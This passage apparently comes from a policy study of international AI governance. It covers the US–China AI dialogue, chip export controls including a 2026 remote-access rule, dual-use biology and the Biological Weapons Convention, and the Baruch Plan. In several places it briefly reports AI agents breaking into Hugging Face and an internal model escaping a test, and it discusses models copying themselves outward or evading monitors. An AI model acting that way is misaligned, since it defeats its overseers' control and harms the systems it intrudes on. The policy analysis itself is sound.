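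VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Xi's sentence in the Chinese account is about AI in general and does not mention the armed forces. Bessent may have been reporting a private exchange, or he may have read a military promise into Xi's general words. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

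There is a good case for such a rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions must stay with people. But there is reason to doubt that an unwritten promise would hold, because the pressure to decide quickly is strongest in a war. Bessent's version is stronger in substance than anything the two governments have put on paper, but of all these steps it is the furthest from a treaty. It also would not have applied to the incidents of 2026, because no agent in them was taking part in a military operation.

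Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Officials discussed AI in September, and the phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments counted those talks as the first round. The Korea Times took the November exchange to be the presidents' own meeting, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' hour-long meeting but mention no separate session of AI officials. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which the presidents chartered in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture has a meeting planned.

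### A hotline or a substitute for rules

People who see the channel as a beginning compare it with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere that August, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement is the closest model for a treaty on AI incidents, since it concerned weapons that might go off without anyone's order. Such arrangements let officials learn each other's procedures without requiring either side to give up any capability.

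The comparison makes the AI channel look stronger than it is, though. The hotline memorandum was a signed agreement with an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters, whereas the only basis for the AI channel so far is one sentence from each side. Negotiations on the test ban also went back to 1958, so little of the credit for it belongs to the hotline. And China has not always accepted American calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence minister declined one from his American counterpart.

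The less hopeful reading is that the channel lets both governments show concern while their companies carry on as before. Kratsios's warning about "drift" supports this reading, because it means the present administration does not want dialogue to lead to anything more. The channel also works only after something has gone wrong. A warning might help limit the damage from an agent that people can still stop, but it would be of little use once they can't stop it.

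The second reading fits the Trump administration's public statements better. The evidence on China is more mixed, since Xi asks for coordination but has attached no concrete duty to it. Either government's successors may treat a working channel differently, and the channel would be worth having even if no treaty followed. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits is whether they produce working arrangements. For AI, those would be named contacts, a shared definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Trump and Xi have another chance to order that work at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but the September documents record only that they intend to attend.

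## Dual-use goods: export controls on chips and models

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in other countries. It is an export control, a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. No treaty limits frontier AI, but export controls already affect who can get the chips used to train it. Some people see these controls as a way to enforce a future agreement, while others think they make one harder to reach.

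### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the control list for dual-use items. The list describes chips by technical parameters, because a maker could escape a list of names by renaming its product. The main parameter for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled group. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is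 about 15,800.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. A dealer can ship H100s to a Norwegian hospital without a licence, but needs one to ship them to Shanghai or to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The rules still apply after the chips have been exported. If the hospital later sells them to a buyer in Shanghai, that sale is a re-export, and the hospital must get a licence from the US government.

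American law covers some goods that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that derive from American designs, software or equipment. Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence. The law also treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. The chip industry association SEMI (2026) describes a "deemed export" as the disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, for instance in an email or on a factory tour.

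### The Wassenaar Arrangement

A licence rule in one country does little if a competitor elsewhere will sell the same thing. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is the main attempt to solve this problem for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. They agree on common control lists and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. China and Taiwan are not members.

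The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment with no legal force. Each member carries it out through its own laws and decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. In CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western states coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc, any member could veto another's export. Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales, but they change the control lists only by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry.

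Russia has been able to block new controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement throughout its full-scale war against Ukraine, while other members were trying to keep technology from its army. Like-minded members have therefore coordinated new controls among themselves and written them into national law. In 2024 Britain, France, Japan, the United States and several others adopted similar controls on quantum computers and some tools for making advanced chips, and the United States waived its licence requirement for countries that had done so. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but it leaves out the countries whose restraint matters most. The United States went further on AI chips, acting alone at first and then pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools as well.

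### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export the best AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The first version of the rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia's A100 had a total processing performance of 4,992 and could exchange 600 gigabytes a second, so the company sold China the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 whose data exchange Nvidia had also slowed.

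A year later, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one based on performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), because chips were reaching China through third countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, to the controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that those rules aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

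In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended chip licensing to most of the world and added the first control on model weights. The control applied to closed-weight models, whose weights are not released, if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about three times the compute of the 10,000-chip, 100-day run described earlier. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable, so BIS could have raised it as ordinary training runs grew.

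Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Commerce Department's interim final rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry for model weights remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore never enforced its only export control written for model weights.

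The Trump administration then loosened the limits on chips. On 8 December 2025 the president said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the US government received 25 per cent. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule that followed in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits. BIS now considers licence applications for chips within the limits case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales, a third-party laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

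Bessent said in November that few Chinese companies had ordered H200s. According to The Straits Times, he said this was because China wanted to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind.

### Chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

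The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 reverses that position. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

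The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer renting just under the limit would need more than three and a half years to complete the 10,000-chip run described earlier, and over ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Renting the same amount in several places would not help much, because the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, and centres sharing a training run would almost certainly count as linked.

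The rule also requires a licence when someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips installed abroad, because a data centre that later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs authorisation for the change of use. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A data centre that only runs recommendation systems for shops or social media is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

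A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

The rule may not survive in this form, because a court might decide that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned these rentals, which surprised the companies that had built businesses on them. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the necessary authority. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

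### China's response

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted.

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and machine tools. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it announced that it would also require licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Applications involving advanced chips or AI research with possible military uses would be reviewed case by case. These rules closely resembled the American ones, although Beijing condemns long-arm jurisdiction.

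China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, so it could lapse before the 90-day period for data centres ends.

### Denying a rival and limiting oneself

Export controls and arms control are easy to confuse because both can use the same numerical thresholds. A state that adopts an export control denies a capability to others and accepts no limit itself. It can tighten or drop the control without their consent, and they gain no right to inspect anything. In arms control, each party accepts limits on itself because the others do. Nuclear supply rules combine the two, since they support a treaty in which most buyers have renounced nuclear weapons.

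In the two-state game described earlier, an export control makes the rival less likely to win, but it leaves both sides free to race. It also has little bearing on most of the incidents of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company, so restricting chip exports to China would not have affected them.

The November rule restricts remote renting of chips according to the customer's nationality. A Chinese drug company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to search for new antibiotics can use them only if the data centre obtains a licence, while an American developer can train even the most dangerous model in the same building without one. An agreement on loss of control would instead have to restrict what customers train, whatever their nationality.

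Export controls do not restrict openly published model weights. American export law exempts published information, and the Diffusion Rule did not cover open-weight models. Downloading weights also involves no shipment that could be licensed. Chinese developers publish capable models too, so American restrictions alone would not keep such models scarce. An arms-control agreement could address the problem only before release, by limiting what developers may train or publish.

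A model that stays inside its developer is not exported, unless a foreign employee's access counts as a "deemed export". That is unlikely, because since November no entry on the American control list has specifically covered model weights. Yet an internal model can escape from a test, as OpenAI's did, and a state worried about its rival's laboratories would worry most about the models nobody outside has seen. Only a rule that the rival's government applies at home can affect those models.

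### A means of enforcement

Despite these limits, supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls would make an agreement enforceable, because few companies supply advanced chips and the machines that make them. If those companies' governments agreed, they could license every large data centre, including American ones, and cut off supplies to any that broke the rules.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The November rule shows that officials can define a limit in terms of computing power, make sellers check their customers' customers and attach conditions to chips already abroad, all of which a treaty would need.

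It is less clear how well such conditions work. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which China may not buy, recently turned up in a data centre used by the state company China Telecom. Chinese companies could still rent chips for about three years after BIS banned sales to Chinese companies in third countries. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to have mechanisms that help verify their location, but the American industry association SIA (2026) opposes it and calls such mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible". Verification could also be difficult because inspectors might have to count chips by hand.

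The leverage may also shrink as the United States uses it. Each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips, and a Chinese supply chain would be outside American control. Bessent's estimate of "many years" would leave time for an agreement, but he was defending his own policy when he gave it.

Another weakness is that the United States has most of the leverage. It could cut off China's supply of Nvidia chips if China broke an agreement, but China couldn't do the same in return. China could threaten to cut off rare earth exports, but doing so would also hurt car factories in countries that had nothing to do with the breach. If only the United States could enforce a treaty, China would see it much as it sees the export controls now.

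### The suspicion of a pretext

The argument against the controls is that they lead China to distrust American claims about AI safety. If the United States says that advanced AI is too dangerous to spread and then races to build more of it, Chinese officials may conclude that the danger is just an excuse for the controls.

American officials have given grounds for this suspicion. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The H200 sales also support it, because the US Treasury takes a quarter of the price, which does not make the chips any safer. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that the November rule reflected domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. Global Times is a state newspaper, but WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the American government.

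China's foreign ministry has said that the United States overstretches the concept of *national security*. BIS has justified the controls mainly by citing China's military and has not presented them as protection against loss of control, so loss of control cannot have been a pretext for them in quite the sense that critics fear. The controls are more likely to do harm later, if an American government asks for limits on training in the name of safety and Chinese officials doubt its motives because of the chip controls.

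So far the dispute has not ended the talks. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* warned that the dispute might affect the planned dialogue on AI safety. But the two governments agreed on that dialogue and an incident channel in September, after almost four years of controls. Even after the November rule, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. This is reasonable evidence that export controls and modest cooperation can coexist. It is weak evidence of whether China would accept a burdensome limit, because nobody has yet asked China to accept one.

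The controls would be most useful for a treaty if the United States were willing to trade them away. It could offer to license more chips to Chinese data centres that accept inspection, and allow the same inspections of its own. American policy is not moving in that direction. Trump suggested to Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, without naming any safety measure China would have to take in return.

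## Dual-use research and the Biological Weapons Convention

Export controls work best on goods. Biologists and their governments have spent decades on a harder case, in which the danger comes from knowledge that scientists normally publish. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Almost any biological research could help a weapon-maker a little, so "of concern" limits the term to the small share that could help a lot.

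### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US government had funded the work to learn whether the wild virus could start a pandemic and which changes in the virus would be warning signs.

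That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Health officials and vaccine researchers were to get the full versions privately, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. Meanwhile the Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and required him to get a licence before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

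All this came too late to settle much, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such experiments in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days but extending the pause to a year. Reviewing a project before it starts can prevent more than reviewing it before publication, and American policy has moved toward earlier review.

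### American policy since May 2025

President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 giving officials 120 days to replace the existing policy on dual-use research. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026, more than ten months late, and was due to apply from mid-November. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society.

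Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the new definition can cover any biological agent. Reviewers must judge whether the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. If a funded project may have met the definition, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. By contrast, federal practices for AI control incidents are voluntary.

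The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, believes the policy rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will also stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Both may be right, because a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers will also cover some useful work. Capability thresholds for AI will have the same problem.

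The policy's main weakness is that it works through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that privately funded research is mostly outside federal oversight, apart from rules on listed agents and toxins. The 2025 order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, but the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* reports that the 1 November 2025 deadline passed without one. The July policy leaves the matter to a working group. A similar system for AI would miss most frontier development, since private companies pay for nearly all of it.

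International guidance on dual-use research is voluntary, but states still disagree about it. The World Health Organization published a framework for governments, funders and laboratories in 2022. In 2021, Chinese, American and international scientific bodies produced the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from talks in Geneva, records that in August the United States wanted to delete a sentence mentioning the Tianjin guidelines, although China had already given up asking states to "endorse" them and would accept "acknowledge".

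### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty on the weapons themselves, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Nearly every state has joined. Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans items by their intended purpose instead of listing them. It allows a laboratory to keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but prohibits an army from growing tonnes of it to fill bombs.

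The criterion remains useful because it also covers pathogens that nobody could have imagined in 1972, but compliance is hard to verify. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which one a laboratory is working towards.

The Convention gives nobody a right to inspect. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty, expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Later investigators documented at least 66 deaths, while New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and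 Their Future* puts the figure at more than 100. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying it.

The Soviet case is a warning for an AI treaty that a party can violate an unverified ban on an enormous scale for many years, but it doesn't prove that such a ban is useless. CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in preventing the widespread adoption of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. However, few armies wanted these weapons much, since they are slow and can infect the side that uses them, whereas governments want frontier AI a great deal more.

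In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its biodefence work and its drug companies. The negotiations stopped that year.

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, but the group has not yet adopted any measures to do so. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. Under the group's procedure, even formally agreed paragraphs are not binding until everyone accepts the whole report. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries with peaceful biology. On verification, including inspections, it would only set up another working group for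 further talks.

The group decides by consensus, and according to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The American delegation also raised questions in August about the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

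### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel considered this a real opportunity because the United States had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades and Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Little came of it. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, the White House published no plan and American diplomats brought no working paper to the Convention's meetings that December. Officials instead held a lunchtime event. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports,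 flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it to AI. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for such a system.

A staff shortage may be part of the reason. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump had nobody working only on biosecurity.

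Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare information. More staff would not remove this limit. Software might detect that a country's purchases of fermenters don't match its declared vaccine production, but inspectors would still need permission to visit the factory.

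### Which AI research is dual use

The clearest case is biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that can propose new proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infected bacteria, not people. Such a result could help a weapon-maker as directly as a virology paper could. Yet the American policy mostly does not cover purely computational work until somebody plans to make the organism in a laboratory. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* lists automated laboratories as a separate concern because a customer might order the physical work remotely.

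It is less certain how much general-purpose models help. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. But answering questions is only part of the work, and in a 2025 laboratory trial language models often gave novices incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The trial is good evidence that exam scores overstated how much the models of that year helped in practice, though it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

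Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run experiments to build better AI, fits the definition of dual-use research poorly. Its products are code and training methods, none harmful alone. People worry about it because it could speed up the arrival of systems that nobody can control, even if no one misuses it.

Safety work can have the same effect. In the training method that Christiano helped to invent, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method was meant to make AI systems do what people want, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that millions of people pay for, which brought more money and competitors into the race. Keeping such work secret would be a poor remedy, though, because rival developers would then build similarly capable models with worse safety methods.

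Publishing model weights most resembles the bird flu dispute, since no one can recall the copies. Journal editors could at least consider cutting a methods section, but a developer cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a finished set of weights as cleanly, and users can remove a published model's trained refusals. But the compromise that failed in 2012 for lack of a system is already routine in AI, where a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can give vetted scientists more access than the public gets.

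### Where the comparison with biology fails

A biosafety reviewer assesses one project and the danger from a particular pathogen. If the reviewer refuses permission, other biologists can still use the same microscopes and sequencing machines. A frontier model, by contrast, is itself a general tool. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) describes AI as speeding up discovery and design in all technical fields almost at once. Refusing to let a developer train a model therefore also affects the chemists, programmers and doctors who would have used it.

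A general-purpose criterion would also do little against loss of control. A developer can truthfully name a peaceful purpose for almost any model, however large, and an agent can escape from a test without anyone intending harm. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same gap for accidents, since a vaccine laboratory that leaks a dangerous virus has not broken Article I.

The American research policy is a better model in this respect, because reviewers consider what an experiment might produce, whatever the scientists intend. An equivalent policy for AI would require developers to stop training and report it if a model seemed close to being able to copy itself to outside servers. But biologists know fairly well which traits make a virus dangerous, while AI researchers have much less experience identifying the abilities that would make a system impossible to stop.

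### Mirror life

Scientists have also called for restraint before a danger exists. In December 2024, 38 researchers wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. It could also spread with few natural enemies.

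The researchers, some of whom had worked towards making a mirror organism themselves, thought that doing so was at least a decade away. They wanted funders to refuse such projects unless there was compelling evidence that mirror life would be safe, but they did not object to making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Nineteen months later the American policy included mirror organisms in its funding ban, in a footnote that Wain-Hobson calls "excellent".

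Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can fairly cite the example of mirror life. Scientists took a danger seriously on theoretical grounds, before any disaster, and a government followed. But this was an easy case, because no company earned money from mirror bacteria, most of the expected benefits were available without them, and a living mirror cell is a fairly clear place to stop. AI developers earn money at every step towards more capable systems, and nobody can say which step would be the last safe one. The restraint on mirror life is also untested, because no one has yet had to give up something they could build.

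### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei proposed the narrow ban in September. In June, he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already called for laws against such use.

A treaty that only banned the use of AI to develop biological weapons would add almost nothing to existing law. Article I of the Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any method, including with AI. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state groups to manufacture them. Someone who used a chatbot to design a biological weapon would be breaking the law in any country that has passed such legislation.

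An agreement would add more if it placed duties on developers who intend no harm. States could require them to test models for dangerous biological abilities before release, monitor for suspicious use and restrict sensitive tools to vetted users. Article IV of the Convention obliges parties to prevent biological weapons on their territory but does not specify these measures. RAND (2026) proposes nine safeguards, including similar restrictions and monitoring, and finds that several become less effective if the United States acts alone. For example, a customer refused by an American DNA supplier can try one abroad. RAND also warns that a state programme is much harder to stop than a lone individual, so an agreement of this kind would mainly help against terrorists.

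An agreement here has better political prospects than most AI agreements, because no government claims a right to biological weapons and Trump has called on every nation to stop developing them. The Convention's working group would be a difficult forum, since any one delegation could block the text. The American questions about "legally-binding" verification also suggest that the United States might prefer a non-binding pledge.

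Loss of control would remain outside the ban, as Amodei's speech implied. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as naming two dangers: bioterrorists with AI and "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them". He proposed common testing standards for the second. A ban on a use restrains people who choose that use, but nobody chose what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A runaway system might one day make a pathogen itself, and its trained refusal to help with biology would be weak protection once it had stopped following instructions.

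The proposal could still help indirectly if it included testing. Governments that agreed to let outside experts examine a model for biological abilities could ask the same experts, during the same visit, to check whether it can copy itself or evade its monitors.

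## What nuclear and chemical treaties show

Foreign inspectors have worked inside missile factories, uranium plants and chemical works for decades, so an agreement that sent outsiders into an AI developer's data centre would have precedents. Nuclear precedents get the most attention. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found nuclear models especially common in proposals about catastrophic risks. The treaties differ in whom they bind, what inspectors count and what members get in return, and they have failed in different ways.

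### The Baruch Plan

At the end of 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who had built them feared an arms race and then a war that would destroy whole cities. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the US government asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan to prevent this.

The experts assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium, run the mines and operate every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could keep power reactors that ran on fuel the Authority had made unfit for weapons, but making such fuel turned out to be technically impossible. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

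President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN. Baruch told the delegates in June 1946 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He had changed the plan so that it left mining and refining to private companies, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.

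The order of the steps was probably harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could keep making more. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

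The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. Each power therefore asked the other to take the first risk. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

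Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better drafting would not have saved the plan. The long dispute over the veto was irrelevant, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

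An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake about the order of steps, for example by opening the lagging country's laboratories to inspection while the leader kept training larger models. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. The episode also offers advocates of a treaty some encouragement. Although the opportunity lasted only about a year, a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world made it official policy to give that weapon up, if only on its own terms.

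### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

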